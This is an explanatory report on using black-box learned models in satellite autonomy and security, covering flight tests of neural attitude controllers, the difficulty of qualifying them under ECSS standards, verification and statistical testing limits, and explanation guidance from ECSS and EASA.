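# Black-Box AI in Satellite Security and Autonomy: Certification, Explanation and the Accuracy Trade-Off

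## What satellites hand over to AI and what makes a model a black box

A black-box model is a computer model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose internal steps they cannot readily follow. Most neural networks fit this description. Satellite operators, space agencies and armed forces have begun to use learned models, many of them neural networks, to spot faults in spacecraft, detect attacks, plan observations and turn satellites in orbit. Spacecraft engineering developed around software whose steps an engineer could inspect, and engineers can seldom visit a satellite to repair it. An opaque model is therefore hard to certify for flight, and people on the ground may be unable to explain its alarms or manoeuvres. Engineers have tried computing explanations for a model's output afterwards, building models simple enough to read, and surrounding a learned model with conventional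 software that blocks unsafe commands.

### How operators run a satellite

A satellite constantly measures its own state, such as its currents, temperatures and wheel speeds. It sends these measurements, called telemetry, to the ground by radio. An operator on the ground uses them to monitor the spacecraft and sends commands back. Rabie's *An Amateur Radio Operator Told a Satellite to Play ‘Doom.’* describes how a command usually reaches a spacecraft. The operator creates it in specialised software, a ground station transmits it as an encoded radio signal, and the spacecraft's computer decodes it and carries it out.

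A satellite in low orbit can make this exchange only during the few minutes it spends above a ground station's horizon. InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram research satellite developed by two German universities, has orbited at about 520 kilometres since January 2025. Its passes last at most about 12 minutes, according to *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), an account of experiments on board. To make something happen outside a pass, an operator has to upload a list of commands in advance and look at the results later.

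Between contacts with the ground, a satellite has to handle faults on its own. The functions that detect a fault, locate it and bring the spacecraft to a safe state are called fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). Traditional FDIR relies on fixed thresholds. Engineers identify how the spacecraft could be harmed, choose a measurement that would reveal the danger, and set a limit for that measurement.

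A simple example is the monitor that InnoCube's engineers added to the satellite's existing FDIR. It runs alongside the steering software and compares telemetry with preset limits, including a rotation rate of 20 degrees per second about any axis. Faster spinning could strain the flexible antenna rods and degrade the radio link. If the satellite exceeds the limit, the monitor switches off the active controller, and the wheels receive no further commands until an operator resets the system. InnoCube can drift safely because it has solar panels on every long side and gains power even while tumbling. A satellite with panels on only one face would need a different recovery.

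### Why operators want learned models

Thresholds usually check one measurement at a time and catch only the faults engineers anticipated, so people have to watch for the rest. The two Earth-observing GRACE Follow-On satellites send data on about 80,000 parameters at each ground contact (Schefels, Ben Salem et al., 2025, *Explaining Satellite Anomalies*), too many for anyone to inspect one by one.

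Halliwell (2026) argues in *AI is ready to run spacecraft* that human operators will find constellations increasingly difficult to manage as they grow. Shield AI (2026), a US defence company, says constellations still depend largely on manual workflows. Ishaan Patel, a co-founder of the startup In Orbit Aerospace, expects fleets to become too large for people to monitor each satellite, according to The Vanguard USA's *In Orbit Aerospace pivots to onboard spacecraft autonomy*. Shield AI and In Orbit both sell autonomy software, so they have a commercial interest in this view. The parameter count from GRACE Follow-On is firmer evidence of the workload.

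Another reason to hand decisions to AI is that a spacecraft can lose contact with the ground. Military users want satellites that keep making decisions when an enemy jams the link. Even without jamming, the plasma around a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere can cut off radio, and a fault at that moment leaves no time to wait for an operator.

AI is attractive for steering mostly because it saves design work. Djebko and colleagues describe classical controllers as slow to design and sensitive to errors in the engineers' model of the satellite. Whitney (2025) argues that beyond a certain degree of autonomy, further progress without neural networks takes substantial manual effort. But wanting autonomy does not by itself justify a black box. The same paper describes ARTMS, the navigation system of the StarFOX flight experiment, which works autonomously with classical estimation and tracking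 algorithms and no machine learning.

### Four uses

**Anomaly detection.** An anomaly detector flags data that differs from the normal behaviour it was trained on. The German Space Operations Center uses one called ATHMoS, which runs on the ground and flags novel behaviour for operators, who decide what to do. It examines one telemetry parameter at a time, using classical methods such as clustering, which groups similar readings so that odd ones stand out. Deep-learning detectors can analyse many parameters together, along with the commands sent to the satellite. One type, the variational autoencoder, learns to compress and rebuild normal data, then flags any stretch of telemetry it rebuilds badly. Schefels and colleagues report that opacity often keeps such detectors out of daily use, since operators must know the specific cause of an anomaly to choose the right response.

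**Intrusion detection** models look for signs of an attacker in network traffic, commands or the spacecraft's behaviour. A model might flag a series of commands that are each legitimate but that no operator has ever sent in that order. *Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a European Space Agency project, describes the purpose of such AI as supporting humans in detecting threats, which is an advisory role. A detector can run in the control centre or on the satellite. On board, it can keep monitoring between contacts with the ground, but operators can't respond to its alerts until the next pass, so designers have to decide whether it may act on its own.

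A **planning system** chooses what the satellite should do next, such as which piece of ground to photograph. In July 2025, the Earth-observing satellite CogniSAT-6 did this in orbit without human help, in a test by the company Ubotica and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The satellite tilted forward, took an image of the ground 500 kilometres ahead, analysed it on board, chose what was worth photographing and turned back to point straight down in time to photograph it. The satellite covers 500 kilometres in little more than a minute, which is too short for a control room to receive the image and send back instructions.

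**Control of attitude or motion.** Attitude is the direction in which a spacecraft points. InnoCube's learned controller, LeLaR, runs on board and sends commands directly to the reaction wheels, which are spinning masses that turn the satellite one way when they accelerate the other way. LeLaR sends a new set of commands every second, and no person approves them individually.

An operator loses some time when ATHMoS raises a false alarm, but a wrong torque from LeLaR can set the satellite spinning before anyone on the ground knows, so LeLaR's engineers put a monitor beside it.

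### From inputs to output in a small neural network

LeLaR's network is small enough to describe almost completely. Once a second it receives 39 numbers, which give the satellite's rotation rate, the difference between its current and target attitudes, the speeds of the three wheels, the surrounding magnetic field and the last command to the wheels. Most measurements appear twice, for the current second and the previous one, so that the network has information about change. Software first scales every number to between −1 and 1.

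The numbers go into a layer of 64 units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own set of weights, one per input, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum *z* through a fixed function, *z*/(1 + *e*^−*z*). This function leaves large positive sums nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The 64 results go to a second layer of 64 units, which does the same with its own weights and passes its results to a third. Three final units combine the third layer's results, and the software scales their outputs into torque commands for the three wheels. InnoCube's modest processor does all this in about 38 milliseconds.

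A training algorithm, not an engineer, set the network's weights. It adjusted them to raise the network's score in a simulator, where a formula rewarded approaching the target attitude and penalised rotating too fast. The final round of training alone ran for a billion simulated time steps.

If the network uses all 39 inputs, it has 11,075 weights and biases. The whole controller fits in a file of about 105 kilobytes. Its designers can read every number in that file, but they cannot tell from the numbers why the controller commanded a particular torque.

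A much smaller, invented network shows where the difficulty comes from. Its two inputs are a wheel's speed and its motor current, both scaled from 0 to 1. One hidden unit computes speed minus current, the other computes current minus speed, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output adds the two results, and an alarm sounds if the total is above 0.5. With speed at 0.9 and current at 0.2, the units give 0.7 and 0, so the alarm sounds. With speed at 0.2 and current at 0.9, they give 0 and 0.7, and it sounds again.

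In the first case, raising the current from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the output to 0.4 and stops the alarm. In the second case, raising the current increases the output. Whether high current causes the alarm therefore depends on the speed, even though every weight is known and is either 1 or −1. A person can still work out that this toy network measures the mismatch between speed and current, which is a good reason for the alarm. LeLaR, however, has 192 hidden units in three connected layers. Nothing in training required any of those units to correspond to something engineers have a name for, and the effect of each input depends on all the others.

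A threshold rule has no such gap between mechanism and reason. "The controller is off because the satellite was turning faster than 20 degrees per second" is both what the software computed and what the operator wants to know. A short decision tree is nearly as clear. It might report a sticking wheel if motor current is above one limit and wheel speed is below another, and those two checks explain the report. But a path of forty checks through a tree with thousands of branches is as hard to follow as a network.

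Controllers can be readable too. InnoCube's default controller follows a formula whose two main settings are 0.00399, which multiplies the pointing error, and 0.0149, which multiplies the rotation rate. A larger error produces a stronger push back towards the target, and faster rotation produces stronger braking.

Djebko and colleagues flew both controllers through seven turns. The learned controller settled to within one degree on every axis in all seven, and the default controller, a two-setting formula, did so in three. These results are weak evidence of how well a readable controller could perform at its best. The original mission never needed pointing more accurate than 17 degrees, nobody had tuned the default controller for precision, and Djebko and colleagues present its results as context rather than as a contest. The learned controller took 44 to 96 seconds to settle in orbit, longer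 than the 14 to 38 seconds the simulator had predicted.

### Interpretability, explainability, transparency

People often use these words interchangeably. Kotowski and colleagues separate them for space operations, and their distinctions are worth keeping:

| Term | Definition | Who needs it in space operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | How far a human can directly understand how a model works | Engineering teams assessing risks and checking the system's logic |
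| Explainability | The ability to give understandable reasons for an AI system's decisions or behaviour | Operators verifying autonomous actions during a mission |
| Transparency | Openness about how developers built and trained a system and how it operates | Those who audit a system or check its compliance |

Interpretability is a property of the model itself, and engineers can increase it by using a simpler model. Explainability usually comes from a separate method that they apply to a finished model. LeLaR is unusually transparent because its developers published the network's design, the scoring formula, the ranges of simulated conditions and the flight telemetry. However, it is hardly interpretable, and explaining any one torque command would require an additional method. If a company kept a three-question decision tree secret, that model would be interpretable to the company but opaque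 to everyone else.

Kotowski and colleagues also make a distinction that matters for satellites, between the security of AI and AI for security. The security of AI means protecting a model from attack, for instance from someone who tampers with its training data so that it learns to ignore a fault. AI for security means using a model to protect other systems, as an intrusion detector does. The detector itself also needs protection, because an attacker who can deceive it is more likely to go undetected.

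### Tests in orbit

Learned attitude control reached orbit on 30 October 2025, when an early version of LeLaR turned InnoCube to its target in 114 seconds and held it within a degree of that target for more than four and a half minutes. The monitor, with its 20-degree limit, was active and could have shut the network off.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory announced its own flight on 28 July 2026. According to AFRL (2026), its engineers uploaded a neural network to a CubeSat, a small satellite of standard dimensions, and within a single orbit the network controlled the spacecraft's orientation without human intervention, steering it to its objective and away from hazardous conditions. The flight also carried two safeguards. A "watchdog" detects when the network is approaching situations that nobody has verified and can hand control to a backup, and a run time assurance system steps in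 when the spacecraft nears a preset safety limit. Both ran in shadow mode, meaning they computed what they would have done while the network kept control. The test therefore shows that a network can steer a satellite, and it produced data on the safeguards without relying on them. AFRL's announcement gave no pointing errors, so outsiders cannot compare the result with InnoCube's.

A commercial test followed in August, when Shield AI ran its Hivemind software on a NOVI Space satellite. The satellite led a constellation of six, of which the other five were virtual. Hivemind balanced imaging tasks against battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health, and the real satellite carried out 189 of its commands over 24 hours. Software from a third company, Sedaro, had to approve each command before the satellite carried it out. Shield AI did not disclose how many commands Sedaro's software rejected,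 or whether Hivemind used a neural network to make its decisions. The test is therefore evidence that operators will delegate tasking to software, but weaker evidence that they will delegate it to a black box.

Onboard planning has also advanced. Ubotica has demonstrated autonomous onboard scheduling for maritime surveillance (SatNews, *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance*, November 2026). JPL has been preparing a one-year demonstration for 2026–2027 in which satellites assign observations to themselves and to one another. In Orbit Aerospace expects to fly its software in early 2027. The software manages spacecraft health and responds to anomalies on board, and it too will start in shadow mode.

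## Why learned models are hard to certify for spaceflight

Flight tests like InnoCube's show that a learned controller can work in orbit. But before most missions, engineers have to show that the software will meet its requirements in every situation the mission might face, which is harder. Space engineers call this qualification. Strictly, certification is an authority's formal approval of a product such as an aircraft, but many people use the word for both.

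### How engineers qualify conventional flight software

European projects follow standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry. The current software standard (ECSS, 2025) requires suppliers to trace unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, to the requirements, the design and the code. Suppliers' tests, analyses and inspections must together cover all the software requirements. For real-time software, suppliers must also show that every task finishes before its deadline, even in the worst case.

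Civil aviation works in a similar way. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that the aviation software standard requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to a requirement that justifies it. Tracing code back to requirements exposes lines that may do something nobody asked for.

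Engineers then measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran at least once. Decision coverage is stricter, because every decision must come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. NASA requires 100% MC/DC for safety-critical software. European standards require it for the most critical flight software, according to *Ensuring Safety in Critical Category 'A' Flight Software* by Arregui, Schriever and colleagues.

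InnoCube, for example, has a rule that limits rotation about the x, y or z axis to 20 degrees per second. One test with fast x rotation runs the shutdown statement, and a second with no fast rotation gives the other outcome of the decision. Both tests would still pass if a programmer had typed x twice and left out z. Testing the rule to MC/DC takes four tests, one with no fast rotation and one with fast rotation about each axis alone, and the z test would expose the mistake.

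### Where a trained network breaks the chain

For many learned tasks, nobody can write the requirements in full. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a system that detects runways. No text can describe every way a runway might look in different weather and light and through different sensors, so developers rely on millions of images to complete the description. They then have to define the conditions in which the model should work, known as its operational design domain, and show that the data represent those conditions.

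An anomaly detector has the same problem because it learns what is normal from examples of telemetry, not from a definition. If the examples contain no eclipse, the detector may raise an alarm at the first one. If they contain an unnoticed fault, it may learn to accept that fault. Attitude control is easier to specify. LeLaR's designers could say in advance that the satellite should reach its target orientation without turning too fast.

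Tracing fails for both controllers and detectors. None of LeLaR's weights implements a particular requirement, so engineers can't use tracing to show that the network does everything it should, or search the weights for behaviour that nobody requested. ECSS warns in its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) that a network trained for one task and then adapted to another may keep such behaviour from the first.

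Code coverage is easy to achieve for a network like LeLaR's, but it is weak evidence that the network works. The program that runs the network repeats the same few operations, with no decisions that depend on the input, so a single test can run every statement even if the network has learned its task badly.

Researchers have proposed measuring coverage of the network's units instead. DeepXplore, one of the tools ECSS describes, counts a hidden unit as covered once some test input gives it a positive value. In the invented alarm network that compares a wheel's speed with its motor current, one test with high speed and one with high current cover both hidden units, but neither shows whether 0.5 is a sensible alarm threshold. Related tools are more useful for comparing a network with the compressed version that will run on a satellite, because they can find inputs for which the two give different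 outputs.

The last problem is inputs unlike the training data. Anyone who reads the 20-degree rule knows what it will do at 500 degrees per second. A network will also produce an output for an extreme input, but it was trained on no examples like that, so its training gives no reason to expect the output to be correct.

ECSS concludes that projects cannot verify machine learning for critical applications with the standard requirements alone. It still advises them to apply the software standards as far as possible, and many of the requirements do apply. The program that runs the network is ordinary code, which engineers can trace and test. A simple network's running time is also fairly easy to predict, because the network does the same arithmetic for every input.

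### A common mistake about randomness

Most neural networks are deterministic once developers fix their weights, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Even so, people often say that learned models are hard to certify because they are stochastic, or random. Training usually involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights. The ECSS handbook makes the same point about determinism, although it also refers repeatedly to the "stochastic nature" of machine learning. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) also describes trained controllers as typically deterministic. The exceptions include models that use random numbers in operation. A model that keeps learning in flight can also change its answer to the same input.

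Engineers wouldn't know what LeLaR would do with inputs nobody had tried, even if those inputs differed only slightly from tested ones. It would command the same torques whenever it received the same 39 numbers, so engineers could replay a failure exactly. But they couldn't test every possible input, because even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10³⁹ combinations.

Conventional software also has too many inputs to test one by one, but engineers can read the code and see which inputs it treats alike. For the 20-degree rule, tests just below and just above the limit indicate how the code handles all other rates. ECSS considers grouping inputs this way generally impractical for learned models. Retraining also produces new weights, so results from the old network may not hold for the new one.

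### Criticality categories

The amount of evidence a project needs depends on what a failure could do. Under ECSS, engineers grade software from A to D by the severity of the worst consequence of a failure. They lower the category by one if a "compensating provision", which can be hardware, other software or an operator procedure, would catch the failure.

| Worst consequence of a failure | Category with nothing to catch it | Category with a compensating provision |
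| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life or of a launch site | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major degradation of the mission | C | D |
| Minor or negligible | D | D |

Software that serves as the compensating provision takes the higher category itself. If a learned controller's failure could end a mission and nothing would catch that failure, the controller belongs in category B. If engineers add a conventional monitor that detects dangerous rotation and switches to a proven controller, the monitor goes into category B and the learned controller drops to category C. The most demanding verification then applies to a program that engineers can trace and test. This is much of the appeal of a safety cage, which surrounds a learned model with conventional rules and monitors. ECSS advises against using one learned model to compensate for another, since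 both might fail for the same reason.

The handbook covers categories B, C and D but excludes category A, which ECSS describes as life-critical. Category A software either performs a function that could fail catastrophically with no safeguard, or is itself the safeguard against such a failure. ECSS also says that engineers typically cannot validate every possible behaviour of a complex learned model. This may be why the handbook excludes category A, where no other safeguard would exist if the model behaved unexpectedly.

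The handbook still covers a learned model involved in a potentially catastrophic function if a suitable compensating provision places the model in category B. ECSS therefore warns that even category B software can have safety-critical effects. It recommends at least a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and work out the consequences.

### What tests can establish

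The most basic evidence is a model's score on data that developers kept out of training. As a rule of thumb, ECSS considers a classifier very good if its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real events that the model finds, is above 0.9. A detector with a score of 0.9 could still miss one in ten anomalies, and one in ten of its alarms could be false. That may be acceptable for a tool that advises operators. For comparison, aviation limits the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour.

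An average score can also hide poor performance in a rare but important condition, so ECSS recommends testing the model separately on subsets of the data, such as the darkest images a navigation camera is likely to take.

**Out-of-distribution tests** use data unlike the training data. They can show whether a model fails badly on unfamiliar inputs and whether the backup systems detect the failure. But engineers choose the test data, so the tests cover only the kinds of novelty they anticipated.

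In **adversarial tests**, engineers look for altered inputs that cause errors, as an attacker might. Finding such an input proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed search is less conclusive because another method might have found one.

**Bit-flip tests** simulate radiation, which can change a bit in a satellite's memory from 0 to 1 or back. Engineers flip bits in the stored weights and measure how performance changes. The effects range from negligible to disastrous. In the common 32-bit number format, one flip can change a weight of 0.5 by less than a ten-millionth, while another turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸. If LeLaR's weights and biases used this format, they would take up 354,400 bits. Engineers could test each flip on its own, but there are about 63 billion possible pairs. These tests measure how well the network tolerates damage, but they can't show that the undamaged weights are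 right.

### How far formal verification reaches

Formal verification can cover every input in a chosen range. Engineers specify the range and a property that the output must have. A tool then tries to prove that the property always holds, or to find an input for which it fails.

The two-unit alarm network is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose speed is between 0.4 and 0.5 and current is between 0.3 and 0.4. Speed minus current is then between 0 and 0.2. Current minus speed is never positive, so the second unit outputs zero. The total cannot exceed 0.2, and the alarm goes off only above 0.5. This proves that none of the infinitely many inputs in the range can set off the alarm.

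A wider range is harder to check. If speed and current can each be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, each unit can reach 0.4, but one unit is always zero because speed can't be both higher and lower than current. The total therefore never exceeds 0.4, and the alarm can't sound. A tool can prove this by considering two cases, one where speed is higher and one where current is. Adding the two maximums instead gives 0.8, which is too high to rule out an alarm.

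In larger networks, each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so 192 units could produce as many as 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Good tools avoid examining most of them, but Levy and Perl (2026) note in *Bounding the Black Box* that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast.

How large a network can the tools handle? It depends on the question:

- **Counting failures exactly.** Measuring what fraction of a range of inputs causes a failure is the hardest task. Levy and Perl report that an exact method took hours on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons and ran out of time after 24 hours on slightly larger ones.
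- **Proving a property with exact logical solvers.** Levy and Perl put the limit at a few thousand neurons.
- **Proving a narrow property with newer tools.** The best tools calculate bounds for many cases at once and split a case only when necessary. In a 2025 competition, several teams entered a benchmark named after VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. Tools can enter a benchmark without solving it, and verification questions about images often concern only small changes to a single picture. One competing tool includes a method that works better on large networks, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

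LeLaR, with 192 hidden units, is tiny by these standards. But controllers are more often hard to verify because of the length of time a proof must cover than because of their size. LeLaR issues a command every second, and each command changes the satellite's motion and therefore the controller's next inputs. To prove that a 90-second turn is safe, a tool would have to follow every possible motion through 90 rounds, and the range of possibilities often widens with each round. Hobbs and colleagues consider formal methods impractical for complex spacecraft control because these methods remain limited to small state spaces and short time horizons.

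A proof also needs a precise property, such as "never command more than the maximum torque." "Flag every fault" is not precise enough, because nobody has a mathematical description of every fault. Formal verification therefore helps least where the requirements are hardest to write. ECSS recommends using formal verification with care and checking its conclusions by sampling.

### How many trials are enough?

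Statistical testing treats the model as a box with inputs and outputs, so it works for a network of any size. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

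For small *p*, this is about 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

The 95% describes the reliability of the test. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would have at most a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 trials. If one trial fails, engineers cannot ignore it. A plan that allows for one failure needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

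Projects cannot run nearly this many trials on real hardware. Even if LeLaR's seven successful turns in orbit were independent and representative, they would rule out only failure rates above about 35%. If each trial were an hour of operation, the three billion trials needed to match aviation's limit would take more than 340,000 years.

Simulators can provide enough trials, but the calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and represent real operation. Neither is easy to ensure for spacecraft.

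Satellites produce plenty of normal telemetry but few faults, so engineers can estimate how often a detector raises false alarms more easily than how often it misses faults. Showing that it misses fewer than one fault in 1,000 would take 2,995 independent examples. A fault that lasts an hour may produce thousands of readings, but these are so closely related that they count as something nearer to one example. Engineers can simulate faults, but the result then depends on whether the simulator includes the right faults and imitates them well. ECSS notes that even high-fidelity simulators differ from reality in ways that are hard to quantify.

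Rare conditions cause a similar problem. If a certain combination of eclipse, temperature and battery charge occurs in one trial out of 10,000, a set of 2,995 trials has a 74% chance of not including it. The model could fail every time that combination occurs and still pass. Some sampling methods reduce the number of runs by steering the simulation towards likely failures, but they too depend on the simulator.

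The spacecraft also changes. ECSS gives the examples of an image sensor that wears out until its pictures are darker than any in the training data, and an engine failure that leaves an attitude controller relying on thrust it no longer has. Trials on the healthy spacecraft do not show how the same network, with the same weights, will perform on the damaged one.

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate for learned models. A regulator would first set an acceptable failure rate and a range of inputs. The RoMA method would then sample small changes to inputs and record the model's confidence in its leading wrong answer. If those values follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often such changes would make the model give a wrong answer. On the 300-neuron networks, its estimates came within 1% of the exact values in under 16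 minutes.

This is useful for comparing models, but an error of one percentage point would be ten million times larger than the one-in-a-billion rate that Levy and Perl use in their example of a car's emergency braking system. They also propose using Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for sampling error, to calculate how many samples are needed. For a margin of error of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. The braking example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that it still needs testing on a deployed system. Their certificate also leaves out explainability and behaviour outside the chosen range.

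### Attempts to close the gap

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, some engineers combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. They might argue that a detector is safe because its data cover the expected conditions, its error rate is acceptable and a conventional limit catches the worst faults it might miss. Reviewers can then challenge each part of the argument.

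*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes how to build such a case in six stages while developing the model. The process starts from the safety requirements of the whole system, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to models that learn by trial and error, as LeLaR did.

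Aerosafe, a method at the satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, adapts AMLAS to European space projects. *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain* (Petrucci, 2025) describes how Aerosafe fits the work on data, training and verification into the reviews that ECSS standards already require. More critical software needs more evidence. Category C needs basic testing and documentation, and category B adds checks on the data and an independent assessment of the model. For category A, which the ECSS handbook excludes, Petrucci proposes formal verification, redundancy and continuous monitoring.

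Aerosafe shows reviewers where to look for each piece of evidence, but it can't supply missing evidence. Petrucci lists changing data, rare cases, explainability and the cost of formal verification as remaining problems. The presentation describes a method but reports no flight software that has qualified through it.

The European Space Agency (ESA) has also funded a project with KP Labs and Airbus Defence and Space to develop a plan and supporting software for verifying learned models, and to try them on telemetry anomaly detection, vision-based navigation and Earth observation. The partners hope the project will help extend the ECSS handbook and lead to a standard for the whole industry. The telemetry case should be especially informative because there are so few real faults to test on.

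Aviation has tried a more flexible approach called the Overarching Properties. Developers argue that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system implements it correctly and that anything else it does is harmless. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) applied this approach to a network that identifies coloured LEDs in aircraft lighting from their electrical properties. Even for this simple task, they found several "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the safety argument. They also reported that commercial aircraft then contained no AI components, even for entertainment.

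Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in which engineers need more testing before they can trust autonomous systems, but their lack of trust limits how much testing they allow. The team's approach is to make tests gradually more realistic. Before a neural network steered a small satellite in orbit, they ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests with the network on the flight processor and eight that added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. In each case, a simulator calculated how the spacecraft would respond to the network's commands.

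The tests on the processor exposed an error in the calculation of pointing commands, and showed that the network was issuing commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. Engineers fixed both before the flight. After the flight, Hobbs and colleagues reran the simulations from the satellite's actual starting conditions and found that they closely matched its behaviour. This match supports the simulator for that flight, but it was not a prediction made in advance. The ten and eight tests were mainly useful for finding mistakes, and were far too few to establish a low failure rate.

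### Which gaps could an explanation fill?

Explanations could help most with the loss of tracing in learned models. Vidot and colleagues point out that conventional software doesn't need a separate explanation because tracing already accounts for each line of code. For a learned model, an explanation might show which inputs led to an output, and engineers could compare those inputs with what they know about the spacecraft.

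Suppose a detector reports wheel faults correctly in every test, but an explanation shows that it relies on the time of day, because all the faults in its data happened during the same part of a test schedule. An engineer could see from the explanation, but not from the test score, that the detector might fail in orbit. ECSS suggests a similar use, in which engineers trace an unexpected response to the inputs that caused it.

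Explaining one alarm is not tracing in the usual sense, because it does not connect the network's weights to requirements, and the explanation may not apply to another alarm. If a separate method computes the explanation afterwards, it can also be wrong about what the network did, so engineers need evidence that it is faithful. A model simple enough to read in full comes closer to being traceable to requirements.

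Explanations can't replace trials, because a thousand outputs with good explanations leave the same statistical uncertainty about the failure rate as a thousand without them. Explanations also can't prove that a controller will stay within its limits, and they don't protect its weights from radiation.

Explanations may help a little with unfamiliar faults. They cannot show how a detector will respond to a fault nobody has imagined. But if they consistently show that the detector does not use a valve's temperature, engineers can predict that it will miss any fault that appears only in that reading, and can add a conventional temperature limit before launch.

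## What standards and laws require by way of explanation

Engineers have mostly advice, rather than binding rules, on how far to explain a satellite's learned model. The European space handbook recommends explainable models but does not require them. Europe's aviation regulator has published more detailed guidance, but it does not regulate satellites. The EU's AI Act creates legal duties, but the strictest of them, which start to apply in December 2027, cover few satellite systems.

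### The European space handbook

A customer can make an ECSS standard binding by writing it into a contract. The *Machine learning handbook* is only supporting material for those standards, so a supplier is free to depart from its advice unless the customer puts that advice into the contract too. ECSS notes that space agencies have not finished their standards for engineering and qualifying AI, so each project has to define its own.

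The advice on explanation is mainly in the guidelines for choosing a model. Engineers should first list their constraints, such as the need for explainability, the data and computing power available, and any need for mathematical proof. They should then try the simplest model that could do the job and, where the requirements allow, a solution without machine learning. A more complex model is justified if the simple ones can't learn the pattern in the data. Even then, engineers should check that the gain in performance justifies the loss of interpretability.

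Suppose a team needs a wheel-fault detector with an F1 score of at least 0.90. If a decision tree scores 0.85 and a neural network 0.93, the advice supports choosing the network. If the tree scores 0.91, the team needs to justify choosing the network for an extra 0.02. The handbook doesn't specify how large a gain justifies a given loss of interpretability, so two careful teams could follow it and choose differently. ECSS asks them to record every model they tried, with the data and software versions, so that a reviewer can reproduce the selection. The advice also assumes that complex models can perform better but are harder to interpret, which some researchers dispute.

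ECSS favours explainability because it helps engineers understand errors. It adds that in high-risk settings a correct prediction is not enough, because people also need to know the reason for it. An operator who learns only that a wheel is "anomalous" can't tell whether to slow the wheel or distrust its sensor.

But ECSS says that some applications gain nothing from explainability, and that performance can come first for those. It gives no example there. Image compression is a plausible one, since engineers can check a compressed image against the original, and a mistake rarely endangers the spacecraft. A fault detector is harder to exempt because operators act on its alarms.

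The handbook lists more than a dozen post-hoc explanation methods, which engineers apply after training to models that are hard to interpret. ECSS warns that each method has its own limitations and gives only a partial understanding of the model, so engineers should be careful about what they conclude from it.

In the handbook's chapter on whole systems, ECSS instead proposes treating the learned model as a black-box component and analysing how its failures could spread. A project could therefore follow the handbook with a model nobody can explain, provided the rest of the system contains its failures. ECSS also recommends AI-specific verification for any system that learns from data, so choosing a readable model doesn't remove this extra work. The recommendation covers even a decision tree if an algorithm built it from telemetry.

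### Aviation guidance: who, when and how much

The space handbook takes its classification of AI and its levels of autonomy from the work of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which oversees the safety of civil aviation. EASA describes most of the explanation it expects in a concept paper, Issue 02 of which appeared in March 2024. EASA can refer to the paper when it assesses a particular product, but the paper is not definitive guidance.

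EASA (2026) released the latest version, Proposed Issue 03, in June 2026 and opened it to comments until 12 August. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train LeLaR, and covers systems that operate with no human present. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it keeps Issue 02's main distinction between explanations for people who build or investigate a system and explanations for people who use it.

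Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need the deeper view. Under Issue 02, a company seeking approval should list these people, with their roles and expertise, and work out what each group needs to understand. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, and help to find any bias left in the model and show that it has no unintended behaviour. These aims overlap with the assurance engineers lose when they can't trace a network's weights to requirements. But EASA considers explanation impractical unless developers have already established confidence in the model's performance by other means.

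The explanation a user needs depends on how much authority the AI has. The table below pairs EASA's levels with satellite examples. The pairing is only an interpretation, since EASA wrote the levels for aviation.

| Level | Division of work | What the user needs explained during operation | Possible satellite example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | AI improves the information a person sees | Nothing beyond existing rules for interfaces | A display that highlights unusual telemetry |
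| 1B | AI supports a person's decision | Enough to use the output in deciding | A detector that suggests a cause and a response |
| 2A and 2B | AI acts under human oversight | Enough to work with the system, or to agree on a plan with it | A planner whose schedule an operator can change |
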